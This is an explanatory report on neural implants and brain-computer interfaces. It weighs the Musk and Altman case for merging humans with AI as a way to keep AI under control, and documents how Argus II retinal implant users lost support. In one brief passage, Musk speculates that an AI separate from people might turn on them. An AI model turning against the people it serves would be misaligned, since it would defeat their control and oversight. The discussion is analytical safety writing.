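# Orphaned Neural Implants and the Case for Merging Humans with AI as a Safety Strategy

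## What is a neural implant, and what does it need to keep working?

A neural implant is a device that surgeons place in or on the nervous system to record from nerve cells, stimulate them, or both. Most implants treat a disease or replace a lost sense. A newer kind, the brain-computer interface (BCI), turns brain activity into commands for a computer. Some technologists think BCIs could help people stay in control of advanced AI by joining brains to machines so closely that human and AI think and act as one. Nobody has built such a merger, but some people already live with orphaned implants, which are implants that the maker or sponsor no longer supports. What can their experience teach us about merging with AI to keep control of it?

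### The main kinds of device

The cochlear implant is the oldest successful neural implant. A processor worn outside the head turns sound into a pattern of electrical pulses, and electrodes in the inner ear deliver them to the auditory nerve. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026), a review by a health lawyer and a neurologist, dates the first cochlear implant that a patient's immune system tolerated to 1969. Retinal implants similarly stimulate the surviving cells of a damaged retina, usually using images from a camera on a pair of glasses.

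To implant a deep brain stimulator, a surgeon threads electrodes into a small target in the middle of the brain. A battery-powered generator, usually under the skin of the chest, sends pulses to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared the method in 1997, for Parkinson's disease and essential tremor. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FDA also allows the method for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, under an exemption for conditions that affect fewer than 8,000 Americans a year. Spinal cord stimulators work in much the same way to treat chronic pain. Vagus nerve stimulators send intermittent pulses to a nerve in the neck to treat epilepsy, and depression that other treatments have not helped.

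Unlike the older stimulators, a responsive epilepsy device constantly monitors the brain's electrical activity and responds to the abnormal pattern of a seizure with a pulse to stop or weaken it.

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are for people who cannot move or speak because of conditions such as spinal cord injury, stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Some BCIs record from outside the skull. Implanted ones differ mainly in where the electrodes lie: in the tissue of the cortex, on its surface, or inside a vein beside it. The location matters for safety because each one exposes different tissue to harm. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence for all three and concluded that it does not support ranking one above another.

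### Reading, writing and closing the loop

An implant has read access if it can record brain activity, and write access if it can change that activity by stimulation. A cochlear implant only writes. The Stentrode, a BCI from the US company Synchron, only reads, according to the trade publication Medical Tubing and Extrusion. A device that only reads can misreport what its user wants, but only a device that writes has a direct means of altering what the user wants.

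Several research BCIs now both record from the brain and stimulate it. In some, electrodes in the cortex produce a sense of touch while others pick up the intention to move. Xing and colleagues describe a study that followed five people with such stimulation for two to ten years, over more than 170 million pulses. The researchers logged 53 sensations that outlasted the stimulation, none of them painful, the longest lasting about nine and a half minutes. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the sessions were intermittent and closely monitored, with limits set in advance, and those conditions are very different from stimulating the brain all day. The German company CorTec has also combined therapy and computer control in one implant. Its chief executive says in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a patient recovering from a stroke used the same hardware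 for both, which the company believes is a first.

Stimulators can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop stimulator delivers the same pulses whatever the brain is doing. According to Foulkes and colleagues, this causes more side effects, lets the nervous system grow used to the current, and drains the battery sooner. A closed-loop stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its pulses in response, moment by moment. The responsive epilepsy device works this way, and so do the newer "adaptive" deep brain stimulators. The FDA has approved one of these, made by Medtronic, for Parkinson's disease. Software controls when a closed-loop device stimulates, without the patient making each decision.

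### One signal, from electrode to cursor

Suppose a paralysed woman with a BCI wants to move a cursor to the right. When she tries to move her hand, it stays still, but neurons in her motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement, fire much as they did before her injury. Nearby electrodes pick up this activity as a very small voltage. In the implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, the electrodes lie along flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain, and the threads run to a unit set in the skull (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). An amplifier boosts the voltage, a chip turns it into numbers, and a radio link sends them to a computer outside the body.

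There the decoder takes over. This is the software that translates recorded activity into an intended movement, word or command. Many BCIs use a fairly simple linear model for it, Saver and Saver report. In its plainest form such a decoder is a weighted sum:

cursor speed to the right = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the activity on one electrode and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the software records the activity while the user attempts a series of known movements, then picks the values that best reproduce those movements. A second sum gives the vertical speed. The computer moves the cursor, the woman sees where it went, and she corrects her aim.

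The weights work only as long as the same intention keeps producing the same values of r. If an electrode shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, or scar tissue grows around it, those values change, the cursor drifts, and someone has to fit the weights again.

Doctors implant Synchron's device without opening the skull. They pass a mesh tube, built like the stents that hold arteries open, through the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. A lead connects it to a receiver-transmitter in the chest, which sends the data on wirelessly, according to Citeline's *Synchron Announces Positive Results From Stentrode BCI Study, Plans For Pivotal Study*. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein, and the first-generation device has 16 of them, compared with 1,024 in Neuralink's. So the decoder maps only a few distinct, repeatable thoughts to switch actions, which it sends over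 Bluetooth to an iPhone or iPad, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). A protocol that Apple announced in May 2025 lets the operating system accept the implant as an input device, so developers don't have to adapt each app.

Some systems add an AI layer after the decoder to interpret, complete or act on the decoded signal. Neuralink's implant, for example, now links to the chatbot Grok. But software cannot recover signals that the electrodes never picked up. A 2025 analysis of ten Stentrode recipients found stronger signals where the electrodes covered more of the primary motor cortex, according to 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Synchron.

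### What each part needs over the years

A pair of glasses goes on working after the optician closes. A neural implant mostly does not, because nearly every link in the chain needs something from outside the patient's body, and often from one company:

- Power. Some implants have a battery that the user recharges through the skin. Others have a sealed one, and when it runs down the patient needs an operation to replace it. One fully implanted BCI on the surface of the cortex still had a usable battery after five years at home, Xing and colleagues note.
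- Replacement parts, which means leads, connectors and chargers as well as the implant itself. When researchers examined 980 microelectrodes that had spent between two and a half and six years in three people's brains, they found damage to coatings, insulation and tips. Connectors that pass through the skin bring their own trouble. In the long-running BrainGate trials, skin irritation and similar changes around the connector or incision made up 35 of the 68 adverse events that investigators tied to the device.
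- Recalibration. Saver and Saver call it constant and open-ended for BCIs. Designs differ: in four Stentrode recipients the quality of the signal held steady for a year, by 虎嗅网's account. Stimulators need a version of the same thing, as a clinician adjusts the current to a disease that is itself changing.
- Software that current phones and computers accept. An implant may stay in the body for a decade or more, while operating systems change every year. Someone has to keep the decoder, the radio link and the app in step with them.
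- A clinician's programming unit. This is the dedicated tablet or handheld controller with which a clinic reads the implant's status and changes its settings. Units generally work only with their own maker's devices, so a hospital without the right one can do little more than switch the implant off, and sometimes not even that.
- Trained staff: a surgeon who knows the device, a clinician who can program it and, for an experimental BCI, engineers who can tell a loose connector from a failing decoder.

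When one of these is missing, the patient's health may suffer. Foulkes and colleagues cite studies in which symptoms returned after deep brain stimulation stopped because a battery ran down or someone switched the system off. In some cases, the symptoms were worse than before treatment began.

BCI users can lose the function their implant provides even when no part of it has broken. A woman in Utrecht with late-stage ALS used a fully implanted BCI on her own at home for almost seven years. For more than three of them, Xing and colleagues report, it was her only means of starting a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year and ended at seven and a half years, when her control of the system had become unreliable. Her team found no technical malfunction. Citing cases like hers, Xing and colleagues argue that interrupting a function someone relies on is itself a safety matter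 if the person has no effective fallback, and that doctors should document a working fallback before implanting a device.

Updating the decoder or the firmware (the software inside the implant) changes how the system behaves, even though the electrodes have not moved. Over seven years, a person with the same electrodes can in effect use several different devices. Xing and colleagues therefore want researchers to record the dates of every version a participant has used, because otherwise they may blame a fault on the wrong version.

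### How many people have one, and where BCIs stand in late 2026

Surgeons have placed more than one million cochlear implants worldwide, but there is no good estimate for neural implants as a whole. Permanent BCIs for movement are much rarer. Saver and Saver estimate that fewer than 200 people had received one as of 2026, though their sources date from 2025 and the number is growing quickly. Other counts vary with their inclusion criteria. One review of long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 found 67 people with implants, and another with broader criteria found 214. Nearly everything known about depending on a neural implant for years comes from the older stimulators and sensory implants, while what is known about BCIs comes from at most a few hundred people.

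Neuralink has moved furthest towards the US market. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the late-stage study a company submits when it asks the regulator for permission to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants so far. Neuralink did not say how many people the new trial will enrol or how long it will run, and the implant remains experimental. The company's *Clinical Trials* page also lists a speech study and a planned study of artificial vision.

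Synchron had hoped to begin its own pivotal trial in 2026, but news came on 12 November that it had stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its second-generation Stentrode in the United States, Australia and Canada. The new model replaces the first model's external cable with a Bluetooth connection to outside devices. The fault that led to the pause was in the implanted lead between the electrodes and the electronics, which a wireless design still needs. The company has found no safety problem and the FDA did not order the pause, 虎嗅网 reports. Synchron is laying off some staff, shrinking its Brooklyn operation and enlarging its engineering team in San Diego. Ten people have its first-generation implant, one of them for more than five years.

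Paradromics, a company in Texas, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it announced that the first person with its implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to talk with her grandchildren on the phone.

Two products are already available outside clinical trials or approved for such use. Science Corporation sells a retinal implant called PRIMA for people with age-related macular degeneration. The company calls it a BCI, though it stimulates the eye and doesn't send commands to a computer. PRIMA has the CE mark required for sale in Europe and is available in Germany, and Science is seeking FDA approval through the same rare-condition exemption that covers some deep brain stimulation, according to Dina (2026), in *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m*. China's regulator has approved an implanted BCI from the company Neuracle (博睿康). It was the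 only one with such approval in early July, and Neuracle had started the process of listing its shares the month before, according to 钱 (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车*.

Most of this industry still runs on investors' money. Science has raised more than $900 million since 2021, and Synchron has raised $345 million in total. Peng Lei, who heads a Chinese company working on ultrasound BCIs, told 钱 that Neuralink had spent a billion dollars in ten years without earning any revenue. Peng is a competitor, but offered the figure as encouragement because investors still valued Neuralink at $12 billion.

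## How is merging with AI supposed to keep humans in control?

Elon Musk founded Neuralink because he was worried about AI, although the company tests its implant on people with paralysis and similar conditions. He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, and thought people would fare better if they merged with them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to a similar view in a different way. They have made the argument in interviews, in a short essay and, in April 2026, in a courtroom, but neither has written it out step by step.

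### Musk's argument: a faster connection

Musk said early on that a high-bandwidth link to the brain, one that carries a lot of information each second, "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to the news site Teslarati. The control problem is how to keep a machine doing what people want once it is more intelligent than they are. The usefulness problem is that people may have little left to offer economically if machines do nearly every job better.

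Musk explained the idea at length to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in 2017 in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Urban starts with the brain's limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger and fear, and its cortex, which plans and reasons. The two often conflict, but a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry", because both feel like parts of one self. Musk wants to add a third, digital part, which he calls a tertiary layer. Electrodes across the whole brain would connect the person to a personal AI running in the cloud. When the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it themselves. When its conclusions conflicted with their plan, they would feel torn.

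Urban found this idea hard to keep clear in his mind. One night it made sense to him that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both.

Musk thinks that whether an AI is part of a person or separate from them depends on how fast the two can communicate. Someone typing with two thumbs on a phone is so slow, in his view, that the AI will carry on without them. He told Urban that the more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people.

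In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quoted in *Human–AI symbiosis* on the fan site Muskwiki, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. One bit per second for 24 hours comes to 86,400 bits, or roughly 1,800 words of plain text in the usual computer encoding. The average is lower because it includes sleep and silence, so it measures how much people communicate, not how much they could. A machine can exchange a trillion bits per second. An interface that made someone a thousand times faster would still leave them about a billion times slower than the machine.

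Urban had raised a similar worry in 2017, pointing out that a computer would still think much faster than its user. Musk agreed that a faster link would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction.

Musk feared both an AI that nobody controls and a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. He hoped the merger would deal with both dangers. An AI joined to a person would not be a separate party with its own side, and if billions of people each had one, they would keep each other in check. He told Urban that one Superman with a bad character is a problem, but a planet full of Supermen is fine. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 for a related reason, to keep advanced AI out of the hands of one company. He described Neuralink's long-term aim as a "democratization of intelligence" in a later interview, Axios' *Elon Musk: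 Humans must merge with machines*. This part of the plan needs mass adoption, because if only a few thousand people could merge, they might become the small group he fears.

That made him want to move quickly. In 2017 he expected healthy people to be using such a device within eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in people with disabilities. That period ends in 2027, and Neuralink's implant is still experimental. The writer Ramez Naam told Urban it might be 50 years before people without a disability began to get brain interfaces, and longer before most people had one.

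### What Musk has said since

At a presentation in July 2019, Musk gave Neuralink two purposes. The first was medical, to cure serious diseases, and the longer-term one was to protect humanity's future as AI advanced. He expected the medical work to pay for itself. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* also quotes Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, who doubted that healthy people would get implants soon. Shepard said that the FDA approves an implant only if the benefits far outweigh the risks, and that any surgery carries a lot of risk. A paralysed person has much more to gain from the operation than a healthy one, so medical success doesn't automatically lead to healthy people merging with AI.

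Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first user when he received his implant in January 2024. He had been working a screen with a stick held in his mouth, and he hoped to send texts, shop and play video games more easily. He also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, according to Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a profile in LIFE magazine. The implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor. It does not put an AI's ideas into his head, although Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain".

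Testifying on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The company's website instead emphasized restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*).

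Musk had a reason to stress safety that week. OpenAI's side argued that he had been comfortable with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). But he had been describing Neuralink's purpose as safety for nine years, so he did not invent it for the trial.

Musk's other reported remarks from 2026 fit less well with it. In June, social media posts credited him with saying that Neuralink could restore speech, sight and the ability to walk, and give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities". The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) repeats these claims, which concern medicine and enhancement.

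In October, Musk returned to his old warning that humanity might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He now suggested that this could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026). Humanity could succeed in that sense without staying in control.

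### Altman's argument: one team instead of two

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that people could start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they could avoid this by working out what a successful merge looks like. He thought merging was "probably our best-case scenario", mainly as a way to prevent conflict rather than to increase bandwidth. He expected two species that both want to be dominant to clash, because only one can be, and thought it would be better to have a single team whose members care about each other's well-being.

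Altman's merge does not require an implant. He wrote that it might involve plugging electrodes into the brain or becoming very close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had already begun with phones, social media feeds and search engines. But he also wrote that our phones control us and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If those are early examples of merging, people can lose some control as they merge with machines. Altman's argument is mainly about avoiding a war between species, which would not by itself keep humans in control, because the most capable member of a peaceful team can still make the decisions.

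### Merge Labs

Altman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, a company named after the idea. It emerged from semi-secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding (a start-up's first big investment), according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*. The investors include OpenAI, Bain Capital and the technology entrepreneur Gabe Newell. OpenAI invested the most, at a valuation of $850 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Simplify's *Merge Labs*.

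Merge Labs wants to reach far more neurons than today's implants do, without pushing electrodes into the brain. Electrodes pick up only the neurons near them, and even the most aggressive current designs go just a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain and still show details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but ultrasound alone gives a weak picture of what each neuron is doing. The company plans to get specially designed proteins into the neurons, probably with a gene therapy, so that their activity shows up more clearly on ultrasound. Software would then interpret the result. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder and a professor at Caltech, says ultrasound might be able to change brain activity as well as read it.

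Most of this does not yet exist in a usable form. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) quotes a promise by Merge Labs staff to "avoid implants into brain tissue". That would still allow an implant inside the skull, and the first device might sit on the dura, the membrane that covers the brain. A device worn outside the head may come later. The company will begin with medical trials, and Shapiro hopes that as many people as possible will eventually use the technology. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

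In its announcement *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI said that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people get a more direct way to express what they want. It said brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It used the word "safe" to describe the devices, but did not argue that they would help people control AI. OpenAI will also help Merge Labs build AI models, and expects an AI layer to interpret users' intentions from weak and noisy signals, so a company that sells AI would help build the software that works out what its customers want.

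Merge Labs says its mission is to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience". Agency, the capacity to act on one's own choices, is the closest of these to control. Blania told Core Memory that, with very capable AI on the way, people would need such a device to be more creative and understand things better. He considers the device as important as the AI itself because it would make AI meaningful to people. These are reasons to want the device, but they don't explain how it would stop an AI from doing harm.

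Altman seems to want something far more modest than Musk's tertiary layer. At a press dinner some months before the launch, he said he would not have anything sewn to his brain, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a "read-only" device, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. Such a device would let him give ChatGPT input faster than a keyboard does, but the answers would still have to reach him through his eyes or ears.

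### Enhancing people, merging with AI and supplying data

People often confuse three claims about what brain interfaces could do. A 2021 forum post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, calls them enhancement, merge and alignment aid. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, even when it could get away with pursuing others.

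Enhancement means using an interface to improve a person's own thinking. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav gives examples such as looking up a fact during a conversation, or holding eleven things in mind at once instead of seven. Better thinking could help researchers make AI safer, but it would help the people building more powerful AI just as much, unless safety researchers got the devices first.

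Merger is a stronger claim and a much vaguer one. niplav looked for a written explanation of how it would work, found none that was clear, and sketched some possibilities:

- The AI describes possible outcomes, the person's brain activity shows how much they like each one, and the AI pursues the favourites.
- The person takes over the part of the AI's thinking that is most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning.
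- The AI acts by itself, but the person can overrule it at any moment.

These are recognisable ways of supervising a machine, but in all of them the person and the AI remain separate and communicate through a channel. Musk's tertiary layer is supposed to remove that separation, and nobody has explained how.

The data claim requires much less. Developers train AI on text, pictures and ratings, which capture only a small part of what people think and value. Brain recordings could add to this training data. For example, a recording might reveal that someone felt uneasy about an AI's answer even though they approved it. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a more ambitious version, in which researchers would use recordings from a very large number of people to map human values in a form that AI systems could use.

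Using brain data to help align AI requires only recording brain activity, and the recordings could come from volunteers who take the equipment off afterwards. Thorsten Zander of Brandenburg University of Technology, who discusses the idea in the podcast *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, works with devices that record from outside the skull. If brain data did help, everyone would benefit, including people who had never used a brain-computer interface. So brain data could be useful for alignment even if merging is a bad idea, and the history of orphaned implants has little bearing on whether it is useful.

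### The merger argument in six premises

Supporters tend to defend the merger as the best option available, without promising that it will work. Musk does this when he asks what other direction anyone would take, and Altman does it when he talks of a best case. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly says it is hard to imagine people keeping a "collective grasp on the world" without new technology, including a closer fusion of humans and machines. But the merger can be the best option only if it would give people control, meaning that they could understand what an AI was doing, change it, and stop it in time. The strongest version of the argument that the sources support has six premises.

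1. AI will surpass unaided humans. Musk and Altman both treat this as more or less certain. In 2017 Musk's evidence was AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.
2. Slow communication is what shuts people out. An AI that had to wait for human instructions would be held up by them, so it would end up acting without them.
3. A fast interface removes that limit. This assumes that people could think quickly enough to use the extra speed, which niplav and other critics doubt.
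4. An AI joined to a person will serve that person's aims. Musk relies here on the comparison with the limbic system and the cortex, though niplav objects that the limbic system is not a more intelligent partner with goals of its own. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that being part of us might tie an AI's motives to ours more firmly than programming could. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it.
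5. Enough people can join safely and in time. Musk spoke of billions of people, and wanted the interface to be ready before superintelligence got too far ahead. He had suggested that Neuralink could pass 1,000 patients by 2026. It had 12 users in September 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Wants To Make Neuralink Surgeries Fully Automated This 2026*, and the total is still far nearer 30 than 1,000. Musk hopes that large-scale production and almost entirely automated surgery will speed things up.
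6. The link will stay available and under the user's control. The user must be able to rely on it for decades, and no company, hacker or AI may use it against them.

The argument depends on all six premises being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%.

Experience with neural implants can test premises 5 and 6, which are about surgery, devices and the companies that maintain them. Surgeons have been implanting these devices for decades, and some of the companies have already failed. Premises 1 to 4 are about AI and the human mind, and they need separate arguments. The record of keeping cochlear implants running, however good or bad, cannot show whether a superintelligent AI would adopt its user's aims.

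The merger's supporters have given premise 6 the least attention, even though Musk's design depends on it in two ways, because the electrodes need upkeep inside the head and the AI runs on somebody else's computers. Urban's list of dangers includes trolls, software crashes, and hackers who might change how someone votes without the person noticing, but it omits the manufacturer going out of business. He pointed out that people can replace a broken computer but not a head, and he expected a large "brain security" industry to develop in response.

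## What happened to people whose implants lost support?

Doctors and device makers had no agreed definition of abandonment until 2024, when Okun, Marjenin and colleagues proposed one in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*. Their work grew out of a Royal Society meeting on neural interfaces in September 2023. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on deep brain, vagus nerve and spinal cord stimulation, and judged only 7 of the 734 results relevant. Most of what doctors had learned about the problem was scattered across case reports and trial write-ups.

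Because the literature was so thin, the definition rests heavily on the experience of the eleven people who wrote it. Two of them have implants themselves. The group also included three ethicists, a neurologist, a specialist in device regulation and a neurosurgeon who had founded a device company. They count any one of four failures as abandonment:

1. Nobody told the patient, as part of consent, who would take medical, technical and financial responsibility for the device, or that no such plan existed.
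2. Those responsible stopped giving reasonable support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, which is how long the maker says it should last.
3. Nobody dealt with an immediate need, such as an infection or a device that needed reprogramming, and this put the patient at risk or could make the device less effective.
4. A trial failed, the consent process had not covered continued access to the device, and the people running the trial made no reasonable effort to arrange it for participants who benefited.

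The definition doesn't specify how much support is "reasonable", or who owes it once the company has gone. Its second point stops applying when the labelled lifetime ends, even if the implant still works and the patient still relies on it.

Okun and colleagues treat "shelving" as a related problem. A company shelves a device when it keeps the device from patients for commercial reasons, even though it worked in a trial. Companies sometimes buy a technology to block it, which is legal.

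### Second Sight: a promise that lasted eight months

The search by Okun and colleagues did not cover retinal implants, but the best-documented case of abandonment involves one. Eliza Strickland, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Mark Harris, a freelance reporter, uncovered it in a year-long investigation of the Californian company Second Sight Medical Products, published in February 2022.

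*How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) explains how the reporters traced nearly a dozen users through the glowing news stories that had followed many of the operations. A handful agreed to speak on the record. The reporters also interviewed former employees, read the company's financial filings and found the website that had auctioned its equipment. The press had once presented most of the users they interviewed as successes, so the investigation describes in detail what losing support was like but cannot show how the average user fared.

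Second Sight's product, the Argus II, gave a crude form of vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic eye disease. A small video camera above the bridge of a pair of sunglasses sent pictures to a processing unit that the user wore, which reduced them to a pattern of 60 pixels. The unit sent the pattern back to a transmitter on the glasses, which beamed it to the implant. The implant's electrodes stimulated the retina many times a second, and the optic nerve carried the signal to the brain.

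Users saw shapes and movement in black, white and grey. Terry Byland, who had the implant, told the radio programme Science Friday that he could make out people's arms and heads moving, and the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing, which helped him stay inside the lines (Strickland and Harris, 2022, *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark As Its Startup Struggles*).

European regulators approved the Argus II in 2011. In 2013 it became the first visual prosthesis approved by the FDA, under the exemption for rare conditions. More than 350 people worldwide received one. Second Sight told them the vision they had was only a beginning, and that better cameras and software would follow.

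The business never recovered its costs. Second Sight invested more than $300 million in visual prostheses over 24 years, while the Argus II brought in less than $32 million over seven years, according to Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022). That is roughly $850,000 spent and $90,000 earned per Argus II user, though some of the spending was on other devices.

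In May 2019 the company decided to stop making the Argus II and concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the visual part of the brain directly. Orion could reach many more customers because it doesn't need a working eye or optic nerve. In a press release republished by NS Medical Devices, the chairman, Gregg Williams, promised continued support to existing Argus users worldwide. In July the company wrote to tell users that the level of support would not change "for years to come", that a full team of customer-care and rehabilitation specialists would stay in place, and that it had secured future supplies.

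Eight months later the company ran out of money. In March 2020 it announced that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees ahead of an "orderly wind-down", according to Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company*. It did not tell the people who had its implants in their eyes. By May it had 12 employees left. It sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves.

### How the users found out

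Ross Doerr received his implant in 2019, the year Second Sight dropped the product, and remembers seeing the lights on Christmas trees that winter. Early in 2020 he learned he could have a software upgrade that might improve his vision further. Then he heard rumours about the company and phoned the therapist who was teaching him to use the device. She told him the company had just laid off the whole team and he would not get the upgrade. Doerr later said disabled people learn that "lifetime support" lasts only as long as the company that promises it.

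Byland had more reason than most to expect Second Sight to keep him informed. He received an Argus I in his right eye in 2004 and an Argus II in his left eye 11 years later, making him the only person with two. He also tested the company's technology and became a spokesman for it. In 2018 he spent five days at its offices trying new software, but the company then stopped inviting him, and he eventually phoned to ask why. In 2020 he learned second-hand that Second Sight had given up on the technology and nearly gone bankrupt.

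Both of his implants still worked in early 2022, but he knew nobody could fix them if they failed. He did not blame the staff, who he said had worked hard until the funding ran out.

Barbara Campbell, another user, lost her artificial vision while Second Sight was still in business. She had used her implant for four years when, in 2013, she heard it beep as she changed trains in the New York subway. The patches of light and dark disappeared, and the implant never worked again. Second Sight had won FDA approval that same year, and on the available facts, Campbell's loss was due to device failure rather than abandonment. Many repairs require a working company, but having one doesn't guarantee that an implant can be repaired.

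### Repairs and scans

Argus II users could replace the glasses and the processing unit if they could find spares. Nobody could repair the part implanted on the retina, and if it failed, the only remedy was to remove it.

In November 2020, one user's processing unit shattered. By then Second Sight had escaped bankruptcy and resumed its studies of Orion, but he had to appeal to other people for help and eventually got a refurbished unit. Others built working systems from leftover components, and a few had their implants removed, according to a follow-up by IEEE Spectrum that StatNano (2023) republished. Removal carried risks and could be painful.

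The collapse also affected medical care unrelated to vision. The magnetic and radio fields of an MRI scanner can move or heat metal in the body, so doctors want the maker's advice before they scan someone with an implant. When Doerr's doctor wanted an MRI to look for a possible brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether the scan would be safe. His dentist was afraid even to take an X-ray, and Doerr had to call and email repeatedly to get someone to reassure the practice. Users' eye surgeons could help somewhat, but they had not designed the device and did not know everything about it.

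Another user told Upworthy Science that he worried about arriving in an emergency room after a car crash. The staff would see from his medical tag that he had an implant and would need to call the company for information before an MRI, but he did not know who would answer.

### The company recovered, but the support did not

Lack of money explains the silence in 2020, but it explains much less about the next two years. Upworthy Science reports that Second Sight raised nearly $78 million by selling shares in 2021 and had nearly $70 million in cash at the end of that year.

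In February 2022 the acting chief executive, Scott Dunbar, was still telling users to email customer service. He said the company would replace damaged glasses and processors case by case, from limited supplies. The company also offered doctors what it called virtual support. Dunbar said staff cuts had made it difficult to keep up the old level of service.

By then the company had sold the equipment and lost the experts it would have needed to build more implants. With $70 million, it could presumably still have paid someone to answer questions about MRI scans. The company wrote to all its US users and the doctors who had implanted the device about the spare parts, but only after it knew that Strickland and Harris were contacting its customers.

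In August 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, a company developing drug implants, to form Vivani Medical. Nano Precision's shareholders owned 77% of the merged company, according to MedTech Dive. Nano Precision's chief executive, Adam Mendelsohn, had said he would try to do what was ethically right about the existing devices, but also described Second Sight's past as "simply not relevant to the new future".

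Vivani put the vision business into a subsidiary called Cortigent. In 2023, Argus II users could expect a continued but shrinking supply of spare parts and no new retinal technology. Cortigent had 14 employees that summer and seven by December 2024. It has acknowledged that the original layoffs made it harder to support users.

Vivani has since tried to take Cortigent public and then to spin it off, but completed neither. In the summer of 2026 it agreed to merge Cortigent with ClearOne, which had sold its conferencing-equipment business and had little left except its stock-market listing. ClearOne had $220,000 in unrestricted cash at the end of 2025, and both companies had disclosed substantial doubt about whether they could stay in business, as Koff (2026) reports in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*. The deal would bring in $10 million to $15 million of new money, which Koff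 expects to fund preparations for a larger Orion trial. If the deal closes, someone who received an Argus II in 2019 will depend on the technology's third owner in seven years, after Second Sight and Vivani.

The Orion implant has held up better than the companies that have owned it. Six blind volunteers received it in 2018 and 2019. Koff's *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (2026) reports that all the implants kept working over six years of follow-up and that fewer than 4% of their electrodes failed. One participant had a seizure early on but had no more after the researchers adjusted the stimulation. Even so, surgeons had removed four of the six devices by the end of the study, and MedTech Dive reports that three of the participants had asked for the removal.

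Second Sight's conduct fits two of the four failures in the definition quite well. It left immediate needs unmet by not answering medical questions, and it cut back technical support while people were still using a recently implanted device. Whether it also failed at the consent stage depends on what information about the company's plans was in each person's documents.

### Autonomic Technologies: when the software goes

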